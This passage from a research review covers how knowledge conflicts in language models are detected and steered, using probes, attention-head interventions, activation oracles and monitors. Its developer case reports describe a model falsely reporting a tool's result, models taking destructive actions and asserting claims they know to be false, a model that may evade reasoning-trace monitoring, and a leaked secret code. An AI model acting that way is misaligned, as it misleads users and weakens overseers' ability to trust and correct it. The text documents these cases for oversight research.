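The percentages leave out answers that didn't clearly match one document. The random vectors made almost no difference, so this direction affects the choice. But steering switched only 41 of the 97 answers from Document 1 and 35 of the 103 from Document 2. Either the choice also depends on other information, or the vector was too weak to change the rest.

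Assefa and Cho also found about 156 feed-forward neurons that produce this signal, mostly in layers 11 to 14. The combined output of these neurons along the source-choice direction separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 0.934, compared with an average of 0.536 for random sets of neurons from the same layers. Their signal was stronger when the documents contradicted each other than when they agreed or when the prompt contained only one. This held even when the second agreeing document was a paraphrase, so the number and length of the documents don't explain the difference.

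The results for a second model, Gemma 3 1B, were weaker. The direction identified the chosen document almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.980, but steering switched only 28 of 960 answers, 27 of them in the expected direction. A random vector switched 2. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The nominal steering strength for Gemma was only 0.05, which may partly explain this.

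### A separate signal for disclosure

The direction that best predicted whether Qwen would disclose the conflict was in layer 17, just before the response began. The source-choice direction was in an earlier layer but at a later point in the text. The disclosure direction's AUROC was 0.767 for any disclosure and 0.855 for answers that disclosed the conflict without choosing a side. Assefa and Cho conclude that choosing a document and disclosing the conflict involve different internal states. The different layers support this, but the difference in AUROC is weaker evidence because the source-choice direction was measured while the model wrote its answer, whereas the disclosure direction was used to predict disclosure before the model started writing.

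Qwen had described disagreements only 35.3% of the time when asked to, so Assefa and Cho applied steering to 109 of the failures. They chose held-out questions that the model couldn't answer without the documents, which reduced the chance that a remembered answer was influencing the result. Adding the disclosure direction produced 20 disclosures at strength 6 and 29 at strength 8. The best result, 46 disclosures, required also using a direction from layer 23 that discouraged the model from choosing a side. In 27 of those 46 answers, the model chose neither document. With both directions, 56 of the 109 answers still gave one side without mentioning the conflict.

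On the Pokémon question, steering made Qwen give both dates, 1996 and 1989, and say that the documents alone could not settle the matter.

Assefa and Cho found that a direction in layer 17 of Gemma predicted disclosure with an AUROC of 0.820, but they did not try disclosure steering on this model. Both models have about a billion parameters or fewer, and they warn that larger models may handle such conflicts in different layers or by different means.

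### Attention heads that work against the answer

Other experiments change activations when the prompt contradicts the model's memory. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts that each stated a falsehood and then began the same sentence again. One prompt told the model to redefine the iPhone as a Google product, then ended with "iPhone was developed by". The model repeated the false answer on 96% of the prompts.

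Ortu and colleagues applied the output layer to each attention head separately to see which answer it made more likely. Two heads in the last layers supplied about 70% of the contributions against the false answer. They attended to the false answer in the prompt, "Google", and lowered its logit rather than raising the logit of the true answer, "Apple". Ablating both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, and multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised that share to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same increase in attention for three heads raised the share of true answers from 30% to 50%. So even when a model repeats the false answer, some of its components are lowering that answer's probability.

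Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results but found that they depend heavily on the prompts. Without the false statement, GPT-2's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so many of the others may not have involved a conflict. The intervention worked best on cars and electronics, where the product's name often includes the company's, as in "Honda Aviator". Asking a question instead of repeating the sentence raised the share of true answers to 49.8%, about as much as changing the attention did. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, changing the most influential heads raised the share only from 15% to 22%.

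A head's role can also reverse depending on the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) removed individual heads from Gemma-2B while it answered questions about capital cities. Removing one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 when the prompt contained a single false sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when the prompt contained a coherent false passage. Two of the four most influential heads reversed like this, so neither has a fixed role as a "memory head" or a "context head".

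Combining interventions can make them less effective. With a coherent false passage, the probability of the true answer was 0.03. Removing the single head whose removal helped most raised it to 0.12, and removing three heads raised it to 0.24, but removing ten raised it to only 0.14. Removing an early head changes the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

The paper's method, JuICE, avoids this by running the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of selected attention heads without intervening, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs to the same heads. Across six kinds of fact, Gemma-2B given coherent false passages answered truthfully 0.2% of the time without JuICE and 73.4% with it, close to the 78.1% it reached with no false passage. A single-run version reached 52.7%, and instructing the model to answer from memory reached 10.5%.

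The remembered answer was therefore still recoverable even when the ordinary output almost never included it. This doesn't show that the model retrieved it during the ordinary run, because the intervention may have caused the retrieval.

### Steering with separate features

Adding a vector to the whole residual stream may change many things at once. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024), from the group that developed the best-known conflict probes, describes SpARE, a method intended to limit these changes. SpARE uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

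SpARE selects the features that best predict whether the model will follow the passage or its memory. To steer towards memory, it removes features associated with the passage and adds features associated with memory:

$$h' = h + \alpha\big(-g(z^-) + g(z^+)\big)$$

The function $g$ converts feature values back into activations. The amounts that SpARE removes from or adds to feature values depend on the current prompt. For example, if a passage feature has a value of 3 now and averages 2 when the model follows the passage, SpARE removes 2. If a memory feature has a value of 0.5 now and averages 2 when the model follows its memory, SpARE adds 1.5.

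In Llama3-8B, on passages with swapped names, steering towards memory this way raised the share of remembered answers from 26.6% to 47.5%, and steering towards the passage raised the share of answers taken from it from 42.7% to 77.7%. Giving the model examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt did nearly as well, with 43.7% and 73.4%. Removing features without adding any left the model unable to give either answer, and adding features without removing any worked worse than not steering.

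Zhao and colleagues also applied their conflict probe after steering. Its performance fell when they steered the model towards memory and rose when they steered it towards the passage, although the passage contradicted the model's memory just as much in both cases. The probe therefore seems to depend on which source the model is using as well as on whether the sources conflict.

These experiments now include larger models. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports steering at 14 billion parameters, both toward an agent's stored notes and toward its trained knowledge. However, these studies mostly measure which source the answer follows. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) has a separate label for answers that contain both candidates, but its main results give only the shares of answers that contain just one.

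### Conflicts within the weights

When both answers are in the weights, the prompt contains no conflicting passage to remove. *Where Knowledge Collides* instead patched activations between two versions of each model, one trained with the contradictory second biographies and one trained without them. The researchers selected cases in which the first version gave the fact from the second biography, inserted activations from the other version, and counted how often the answer switched to the first biography's fact.

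They repeated the test with facts from DYNAMICQA, which are about real subjects. The table shows the share of answers that switched when they patched the best layer, and when they used JuICE to amplify the 30 heads that most favoured the desired answer.

| Model | Best layer, invented people | Best layer, real subjects | JuICE, invented people | JuICE, real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
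| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

Every intervention in the table was less effective on real subjects. One likely reason is that fewer heads favoured only one of the two answers. The real cases aren't entirely natural either, because the researchers further trained the models on contradictory passages about those subjects.

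The high figures for JuICE are also little evidence that an overseer could recover an unknown conflict. The researchers knew both answers and chose heads that raised the logit of the one they wanted, so it's not surprising that amplifying those heads produced it. An overseer who didn't know the competing answer couldn't choose heads this way.

The researchers found no good candidate for a fixed set of heads, which would be easier to monitor. Patching the heads that were influential in at least half of the conflicts switched 5% to 52% of answers about invented people, depending on the model, and 3% to 29% of those about real subjects. The researchers suggest that separate components retrieve each fact and that the stronger signal determines the answer, but acknowledge that a more thorough search might find a shared mechanism.

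### Steering before the model has settled

If steering changes a model's answer more easily when other answers are still likely, ease of steering might show that the model is undecided. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama-3.2 3B Instruct. In one problem, selling a book for 27.50 gives a 10% profit, and the model has to find the percentage profit or loss at 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit, but the model's written reasoning led to a 3% loss.

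Zur and colleagues restarted the model many times from each token of its reasoning to estimate the probability of each final answer. They also made a steering vector from 500 runs that ended in the correct answer and 500 that didn't. They added this vector to the model's activations from each token onwards and measured how much more often the model reached the correct answer.

Steering worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss", the 114th token. The probability of the correct answer then dropped sharply, and steering almost stopped working. Across the tokens, the logarithm of steering success had a correlation of 0.57 with the logarithm of the correct answer's original probability. Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best when the model is unsure.

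The study covers only four problems, and part of the correlation has a simpler explanation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering in terms of log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. A vector that adds 2 to an answer's log odds raises its probability to 0.88 if it started at 0.50, but only to 0.07 if it started at 0.01. The same vector would therefore have a larger effect on an evenly balanced choice, even if the model represented its uncertainty only in its answer probabilities. The word "loss" also stays in the text, so a steered model would have to contradict its own reasoning to answer "profit".

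A second experiment tested more directly whether the activations represent alternative outcomes. On ten problems, Zur and colleagues trained probes to predict the probabilities of the final answers. The average error, measured as a divergence between distributions, was 0.11 using Llama's activations and 0.19 using those of another model, Gemma-2 2B, given the same text. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85. Most of the useful information was therefore available from the text, but Llama's activations seemed to contain some that the text did not.

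### Revealing a disclosure or creating one

When steering makes Qwen 0.8B report a disagreement, the model may have already registered the conflict and failed to mention it. Alternatively, steering may simply make the model more likely to start with words such as "The documents contain conflicting dates", because Assefa and Cho made the disclosure direction by comparing answers that describe a disagreement with answers that don't. Once the model has written those words, it can find both dates in the prompt, even if it had never compared them before. The steered Pokémon answer fits either explanation.

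Assefa and Cho report disclosure steering only on contradictory documents, where it worked in 42% of the selected failures. A further test is to apply the same vector when the documents agree. If steering also produced reports of a conflict for about 42% of agreeing pairs, it would be creating those reports regardless of the documents. A much lower rate would show that the effect depends on what the documents contain, although the model might still be comparing them only because of the steering.

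To rule that out, researchers could block attention to the documents from the point where steering begins. If the model still named both dates, it must have used information it had gathered from the documents before then. Researchers could also measure a conflict signal in each prompt before steering. If steering reveals suppressed conflicts, it should work more often on prompts where that signal is strong.

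Even a successful result might not describe the model's normal behaviour. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a proof that steering can produce activations that no prompt would produce. Weaker steering reduces this concern, but the best result on disclosure required strengths of 10 and 12 in two layers, compared with 3 for changing which document the model chose.

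Cases where steering fails to produce a disclosure are also hard to interpret. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) found information about causal structure inside a model but could not reliably make the model use it in its answers. The 56 answers that stayed one-sided under steering therefore don't show that Qwen missed the conflicts.

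## What access to activations adds to text and samples

Access to activations is worthwhile only if it improves on what an overseer can already detect from the prompt, the answer, repeated samples and token probabilities combined. Studies of probes often report how well a probe does alone or against one simple alternative, which doesn't test this.

### Measuring the gain

A fair comparison first trains a detector $S$ on all the output-side information. It then trains a second detector that also receives the activations $H$, with the same prompts for training and the same prompts for testing. The value of the activations is the difference:

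$$\text{gain} = \text{AUROC}(S + H) - \text{AUROC}(S)$$

The probe's own AUROC is a poor measure of this difference. Suppose 100 bridge prompts contain contradictory documents and 100 contain agreeing ones. A second language model reads the documents and flags 98 of the contradictory pairs and 2 of the agreeing ones, for an AUROC of 0.98. A probe flags 95 and 5, for an AUROC of 0.95. If the second model's 4 mistakes are all among the probe's 10, the second model is right whenever it disagrees with the probe, and combining the two raises the AUROC from 0.98 to at most 0.981.

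A probe is useful to the extent that it corrects errors in the other evidence. Suppose another probe flags only the two contradictory pairs that the second model missed. Its own AUROC is 0.51, barely better than guessing, but adding it raises the combined AUROC to 0.99.

Denamganaï (2026) makes a related point in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, that a monitor that reads activations can only outperform one that reads the transcript on questions the transcript doesn't settle. The transcript doesn't settle what the model remembers or whether the losing document affected the answer, so activations have more room to help there.

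### Against a full set of output-side evidence

Li, Ma and Wang (2026) ran this comparison on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They tested detectors for wrong answers, not for conflicts. In one task, the model had to recall the catalogue number of a cyberattack technique or software weakness from its name and description. A response counted as wrong if it contained a number that isn't in the catalogue. The other task was to answer multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

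The researchers trained a separate classifier on each of five kinds of evidence: the answer itself, its text, the prompt, surface features such as the answer's length, and a group of measurements that included token probabilities and agreement among samples. Another classifier combined the five scores. The researchers then gave this classifier a sixth score, from a probe at a layer they had fixed in advance.

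| Model and task | Output-side evidence | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. The probes did much better on recall than on multiple choice, but added much less on recall. For Qwen, a classifier given only the catalogue number, which a real overseer would just look up, reached 0.9826. The same number could occur in both the training and test data, so this classifier may have partly memorised which numbers were invented.

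The gain also depends on how thoroughly the baseline uses the text. In the multiple-choice task, the baseline at first included only the text of the option that the model chose. Qwen usually replied with a single letter, but Llama wrote explanations. Adding the full responses raised Llama's baseline to 0.7689 and reduced its gain from 0.0596 to 0.0387, so about a third of what the activations had seemed to add was available in the text. Qwen's gain hardly changed, falling to 0.0277.

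The gain from activations grew when the researchers weakened the baseline by removing the token probabilities and sampling measurements, although the final detector got worse.

The differences between the tasks look smaller when we compare the share of remaining mistakes that the activations removed. An AUROC of 0.9889 means the detector misranks 1.11% of pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so a gain of 0.0016 removes about a seventh of those mistakes. With the fuller text included, the activations removed 14% to 17% of the misranked pairs for both models on both tasks. They therefore contained some extra information, but on recall the baseline had left very few mistakes to correct.

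A small gain can also result from a weak probe. For Qwen's recall answers, the researchers turned each catalogue number into a statement that it exists and read the activations for that statement. This raised the probe's own AUROC to 0.9780 and the gain to 0.0043, which is still small. On multiple choice, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network cut the gain from 0.0289 to 0.0045. These figures are therefore estimates of what particular probes could add, and a better probe might add more.

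### Does the monitor need the original run?

If activations contain information about how a model reached its answer, a monitor should do better with activations from the run that produced the answer than with activations from a similar run. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a behaviour fairly close to conflict. Four open models read an anecdote from an online forum and answered with one letter whether its author was in the wrong. The user's message included a hint, such as a remark that the user thought the author was in the wrong.

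The researchers kept only the answers that agreed with the hint. They labelled an answer positive if the model had answered differently without the hint, and negative if it had given the same answer. In the positive cases, the user's opinion overrode the model's own answer, and the model could not disclose this in a one-letter reply. The transcript has the same form in both cases, a hint followed by a letter that agrees with it.

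The monitor was a small set of extra weights that the researchers switched on only after the model had answered. It used what the model had computed during the conversation to give a yes-or-no prediction of whether the answer would have changed without the hint. The researchers then trained the same kind of monitor on three substitutes for the original run, in which the model processed a paraphrase of the anecdote, the original wording packed into a single message, or the original conversation after a notice that this was a replay. Every monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run.

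| Evidence | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Margin between the two answer letters | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor on the paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor on the single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor on the replay | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor on the original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

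The original run always had the highest average, but its lead over the best substitute was at most 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B, the lead was 0.004, which could be due to chance.

The result suggests that an overseer who has the transcript and a copy of the model could recover most of the information later, even if nobody recorded the original activations. It does not show that text alone would do nearly as well, because the substitutes are also activations from the same model.

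The margin between the two letters can be computed from the model's output without access to its layers, and it performed nearly as well as the monitors. The researchers didn't combine the margin with the text in one baseline, so the monitors' gain over all the output-side evidence is unknown. The margin was also unreliable on a second task, in which a model reviewed code and the tool's output contained a planted instruction to accept the code. For Qwen3-14B, the margin's AUROC on this task was 0.56, compared with 0.94 for the monitor on the original run. For Gemma-4-12B, the margin scored 0.82 and the monitor 0.80, but that difference could be due to chance.

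Paraphrasing changed the label of roughly one forum example in six or seven. The model had followed the hint with both wordings of these examples, so the label could change only if its answer without the hint depended on the wording. All the detectors did worse on these examples than on the rest, and the margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower. The monitors trained on the original run had the highest average on these examples for every model, often by more than usual.

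These examples matter here because the model probably had only a slight preference between the verdicts without the hint. If rewording the prompt can change the model's verdict, a reader can't tell from the prompt's meaning which verdict the hint had to overcome. The same would be true of a bridge question on which the model was almost evenly split between 1931 and 1934. Activations seem most likely to add something in such close cases, which are also the ones an overseer would most want to know about. The evidence is limited because an average run had only 126 to 172 such test examples per model. Some paraphrases may also have changed a detail that mattered to the verdict.

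In another experiment on Qwen3-14B, the monitors read runs without a hint and predicted whether a given hint would change the answer. The original run helped there too, so the activations may contain information about how easily the model's answer could change, even before anything contradicts it. Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know where the advantage comes from.

### A narrow margin and a wide one

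How useful a probe seems depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) built sets of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail. One set asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and also mentions the laboratory's floor area, which ranges from 10 to 80 square metres. An equation solver confirmed that the floor area can't affect the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the correct answer of 36 joules every time, but the probability it assigned to that answer was 2.8 times as high with the smallest area as with the largest.

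The researchers called a set "sensitive" if changing the detail lowered the probability of the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65. Half of the 140 labelled sets were sensitive. Some of the largest effects came from irrelevant numbers that nearly matched the answer, which resembles competition between two candidate answers. In one problem, a torque of 6.9 newton-metres in a separate system lowered the probability of the correct answer, 6.928, by a factor of more than 20,000. But the label measures sensitivity to an irrelevant detail, and many sensitive sets don't contain a plausible rival answer.

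A probe on layer 18 predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a classifier that used only the entropy of the next token, 0.651 for one that used the words of the problem, and 0.599 for one that used the model's written reasoning. With 135 sets in the test, the difference of 0.033 between the probe and entropy had a 95% confidence interval from -0.074 to 0.141, so the results don't establish which of the two is better. When each detector raised false alarms on 10% of the stable sets, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive sets and entropy missed 64%. The comparison also favored the probe because layer 18 was the best of 28 layers.

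Adding activations to Mishra's baseline of nine output-side measurements raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, with an interval for the gain that just includes zero. The baseline scored 0.022 below entropy alone, even though entropy was one of the nine measurements. Li, Ma and Wang guard against this by checking that their combined baseline is no more than 0.02 below any of its parts, a check Mishra's baseline would fail. The gain would be 0.045 instead of 0.067 if measured from entropy alone.

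Probes can also outperform output-side methods by a wide margin. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models right and wrong answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which are designed around popular misconceptions, and tested how well each method told right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen2-7B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.52 for token entropy. Asking the model whether an answer is true and using the probability of "true" as the score reached 0.64.

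Models tend to repeat popular misconceptions confidently, so questions about them produce many of the self-consistent errors that resampling can't detect. On three sets of more ordinary questions, the advantage of using activations largely disappeared. Asking Qwen2-7B whether the answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 for a simple classifier on its activations.

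The 0.58 may also understate how well semantic entropy can perform, because the experimenters supplied the answers. The spread of sampled answers to a question is the same whether the experimenters supply the right answer or the wrong one, so the method is poorly suited to telling the two apart. The comparison also didn't include an output-side method in which a second model reads the question and answer, and such a model might well recognise a common misconception.

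A misconception could reflect an intra-memory conflict if the training data contained both the myth and the correction. But the probe learned to separate true answers from false ones, and it would do that just as well for a fact the model had seen in only one version. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also transferred poorly, with average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the other question sets.

### Models that describe activations in words

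A probe answers only the question it was trained on. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer any question about another model's activations, so an overseer could simply ask it whether two documents disagree. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, record vectors from the model under study, called the target, and insert them into the oracle's prompt at placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the oracle's own activation $h$ becomes

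$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $v$ is the recorded vector and the double bars denote length. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the target's activation, scaled to a size it can handle. A question in ordinary language follows the placeholders. Karvonen's group trained the oracles on about a million examples, including questions about system messages, yes-or-no classification and predicting nearby text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 GPU-hours for a 70-billion-parameter model.

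The main difficulty is showing that an oracle reveals more than the input text does. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier method of the same kind on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Llama-3.1-8B answered 64% correctly on average when given the activations, and an ordinary copy given only the text also scored 64%. Ministral scored 61% with the activations and 68% with the text alone. The researchers could also reconstruct the target model's prompt from its activations well enough to answer most of the questions from the reconstruction. A good score on such questions is therefore not evidence that the method reads anything beyond the prompt.

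They then trained the target on facts about invented people, so that the answers were in its weights but not in the prompt. When the names and facts were all fictional, the method never gave a correct answer. They also did the reverse and trained only the model that describes the activations. Its details matched the invented facts in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the type of fact, even though the target had never learned them. Some of these matches must be lucky guesses, because each type of fact had at most ten possible values, but the higher figures suggest that the describing model was reporting its own knowledge.

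This would be a serious problem for detecting context-memory conflicts. If the target's stored answer is 1931 and the oracle's is 1934, the oracle might output 1934 when queried about the target's memory. An overseer could easily mistake this difference between the two models for a conflict inside the target.

More varied training seems to help. On a similar test with invented people, the oracles from Karvonen and colleagues gave the correct fact about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. For target models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, their oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The word wasn't in the prompt, so this is better evidence that oracles can recover something the text doesn't state.

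Training an oracle on the model it will inspect can make the oracle less accurate. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models that were hiding a word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. The figure was 71% for oracles trained on models that hid a different word, and 35% for those trained on models that hid the same word. Probes could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. These oracles may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout their training and never helped them answer a question. If an oracle doesn't mention a conflict, that would therefore be weak evidence that there wasn't one.

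Oracles also output guesses when they lack the information to answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ways of estimating how far to trust an answer, using four oracles and 20 secret words. The oracles' numerical confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.40 to 0.53, which is roughly chance or worse. Agreement among 20 sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.89 at a temperature of 1, and gave the best-calibrated confidence for free-text answers once the researchers tuned the temperature. But this method again requires repeated sampling.

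Scoring each of the 20 candidate words worked best, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. It also raised accuracy to 53–65%, from 22–43% with free-text answers. An overseer with contradictory documents could likewise list the competing answers as candidates. But equal scores for two competing dates, such as 1931 and 1934, could mean either that the target's activations contain both dates or that the oracle can't read either one.

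A natural language autoencoder uses two models. One writes an English description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector points in nearly the same direction as the original. This training does not require the description to rule out similar but false descriptions.

Denamganaï used one released autoencoder to test whether an overseer could tell correct descriptions of an activation from false ones. For each description, he measured how closely the activation rebuilt from it matched the real one. The correct description gave a closer match than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It gave a closer match than a fluent alternative with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 such comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from the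 50% expected by chance. The false claims were about the content of the conversation, which anyone could check in the transcript, so false claims about the model's own processing may be even harder to detect.

Conflict detection depends on distinguishing between claims about the same topic. "The documents give different opening years" and "the documents give the same opening year" would both describe the conversation's topic well, but they differ on whether the documents conflict.

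None of these tests of oracles and autoencoders checked whether the description mentioned a contradiction between documents given to the target. Such a test would need a baseline in which an ordinary model reads the same documents. A conflict between a document and the target's memory would be more revealing, provided that the target and the oracle had learned different answers.

### The four methods side by side

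The last column of the table separates evidence from planted conflicts from evidence about wrong answers.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it detects | What it misses | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the answer and reasoning trace | Text only | One run and a reader or judge model | Conflicts that the model mentions | Silent resolutions; the reason for a hedge | Conflict tests for disclosure; **error detection** for stated confidence |
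| Repeated samples | Permission to run the prompt many times | Often 5 to 10 runs, and usually a model to group the answers | Rival answers that the model gives fairly often | Rivals it rarely gives; whether variation comes from conflict or ignorance | Mostly **error detection** |
| Token probabilities and logit lens | Probabilities from the provider; model internals for the lens | One run | Near-ties between tokens, and rivals that lead in earlier layers | Conflicts that one side dominates; information that doesn't favour a particular token | Conflict tests, mostly in small models; **error detection** for confidence scores |
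| Probes on activations | Weights or recorded activations | Labelled examples and training, then one run | Differences like those in the training data, even if the answer doesn't show them | Unfamiliar kinds of conflict; whether the model used the information | Conflict tests for detection; mostly **error detection** for the gain over output-side evidence |

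## Developers' case reports and tests of monitors

During training, Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem about the area of a triangle. In its reasoning, it repeatedly calculated the correct answer, 24, but then wrote 48. One line reads "I keep writing 48 by accident." Its final response derived 24 in one sentence and gave the area as 48 cm² in the next, without mentioning the discrepancy. Anthropic describes this case in the model's system card, a developer's published report on how it tested a model, and calls the behaviour "answer thrashing".

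Anthropic's training process had wrongly rewarded 48 as the answer to this problem. To find out whether the model had memorised that answer, Anthropic used an attribution graph, which traces how a model's internal features contributed to an output. The graph led from "48" back to a feature that was already active while the model read the problem. An activation oracle, applied to a token in the problem, produced the explanation "the standard answer is 48". The oracle is weaker evidence because Anthropic made it from an early version of the same model, which may have memorised the same answer. A memorised answer still seems to have competed with a calculated one, although nothing in the prompt suggested 48.

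In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic partly corrected this account. Thrashing also occurred on text such as variable names in code, so wrong labels can't explain all of it, and Anthropic now points to memorised sequences more generally. In most cases the model recovered and gave the user the right output, so only the reasoning showed the conflict. Occasionally it did not recover and returned something like an empty list.

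The Opus 4.6 card also describes a conflict between the model's own answer and a tool's result. Anthropic gave the model a maths problem and a tool that returned 492, although the correct answer was 491. The model claimed that the tool had returned 491. The attribution graph contained two competing mechanisms. One attended to the tool's result and promoted an answer ending in 92. The other, which had more influence on the output, attended to an answer ending in 91 that the model had already computed while reading the question.

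The user therefore got the right answer with a false account of what the tool had returned. Anthropic had suspected intentional deception because deception-related features were active, but concluded from the graph that the model had simply drawn on its earlier computation. Some deception features became active after the model wrote 491, and an oracle applied at that point described "a subtly wrong answer". By then both numbers were in the text, so this doesn't show that the model had detected the discrepancy before answering. A program comparing the tool's output with the model's report would have caught the false report without using the model's activations, but couldn't have explained the cause.

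### How Anthropic found these cases

Anthropic found thrashing by reviewing training transcripts, and found the tool case through automated audits that put the model in unusual situations. It also monitored features for a preselected list of concepts on a fraction of the transcripts from later training. A Claude model then filtered the results for notable cases. These methods are good for finding examples, but they can't show how common hidden conflicts are.

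Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which would put Opus 4.6 at around 0.03%. The estimate counts only conflicts that the model wrote out in its reasoning, so it would miss a case where the model settled on 48 without ever writing 24. Anthropic doesn't expect thrashing to be common outside training, and gives no rate for the tool case. A feature related to panic was active in about 0.5% of Opus 4.6's reinforcement learning episodes, but it also appeared in many long reasoning traces without any expressed distress, so it doesn't measure conflict either.

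Later system cards describe related behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, while its activations indicated that it represented those actions as transgressive. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, when the harm seemed low, this model more often went along with system prompts that asked it to assert claims it "knows to be false". These instructions contradict the model's parametric memory, and a user who can't see the system prompt may get no sign of the conflict.

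Mythos 5.1 was also among the models best able to control the contents of their reasoning traces, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. If so, fewer conflicts could appear in the traces even if the model has just as many. All these reports come from one developer, so they provide no comparison with other companies' models.

### Missing an instruction, misranking it or breaking it anyway

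Case reports don't show at what point a model usually mishandles a conflict. Kariyappa and Suh (2026) studied this for instructions with a clear ranking in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*. A model that breaks the higher-ranked instruction may have failed to identify one of the instructions, identified both but resolved the conflict wrongly, or resolved it correctly in its reasoning but not followed that resolution in its answer.

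One study tested Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on *IHEval* conflicts between the system message and the user's message, with zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between the two messages. When a model broke the system message's rule, a judge model read the tested model's reasoning trace and labelled where the process had first gone wrong.

Failures generally became more common as more text separated the instructions. On formatting rules, Qwen mostly resolved the conflict wrongly when no text separated the instructions. With more text in between, it increasingly left out or misstated an instruction in its traces. The pattern differed for requests that tried to extract protected information, where Qwen still mostly resolved the conflict wrongly, while Claude's failures mostly came after correct reasoning. In one run, the system message contained a secret code that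 the model was not allowed to reveal, and the user asked for pseudocode describing the system message. The model wrote in its trace that the code must not appear in the response, but then included it.

Kariyappa and Suh treat the traces as evidence rather than a complete record of the computation. They also classify one kind of failure inconsistently. When a trace mentions both instructions but not that they conflict, they count this as a failure to resolve the conflict in the main text, but as a failure to identify an instruction in the appendix. The results therefore can't show how often a model read both instructions without comparing them.

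In a separate test, the system message told Gemma to respond only in English, and the user's last message asked it to rewrite its previous reply in French. With one exchange between those messages, Gemma stayed in English 61.7% of the time. With eight exchanges, it never did. But when a separate prompt asked whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, or whether the reply had broken one, Gemma was almost always right.

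The prompt for checking the user's message may have made this easier, because its only sample output reported a conflict. As in *ConInstruct*, the question may also cause the model to make a comparison that it doesn't make while doing the task, so the result doesn't establish that Gemma had detected the conflict when it wrote in French.

### Checking the request or the draft

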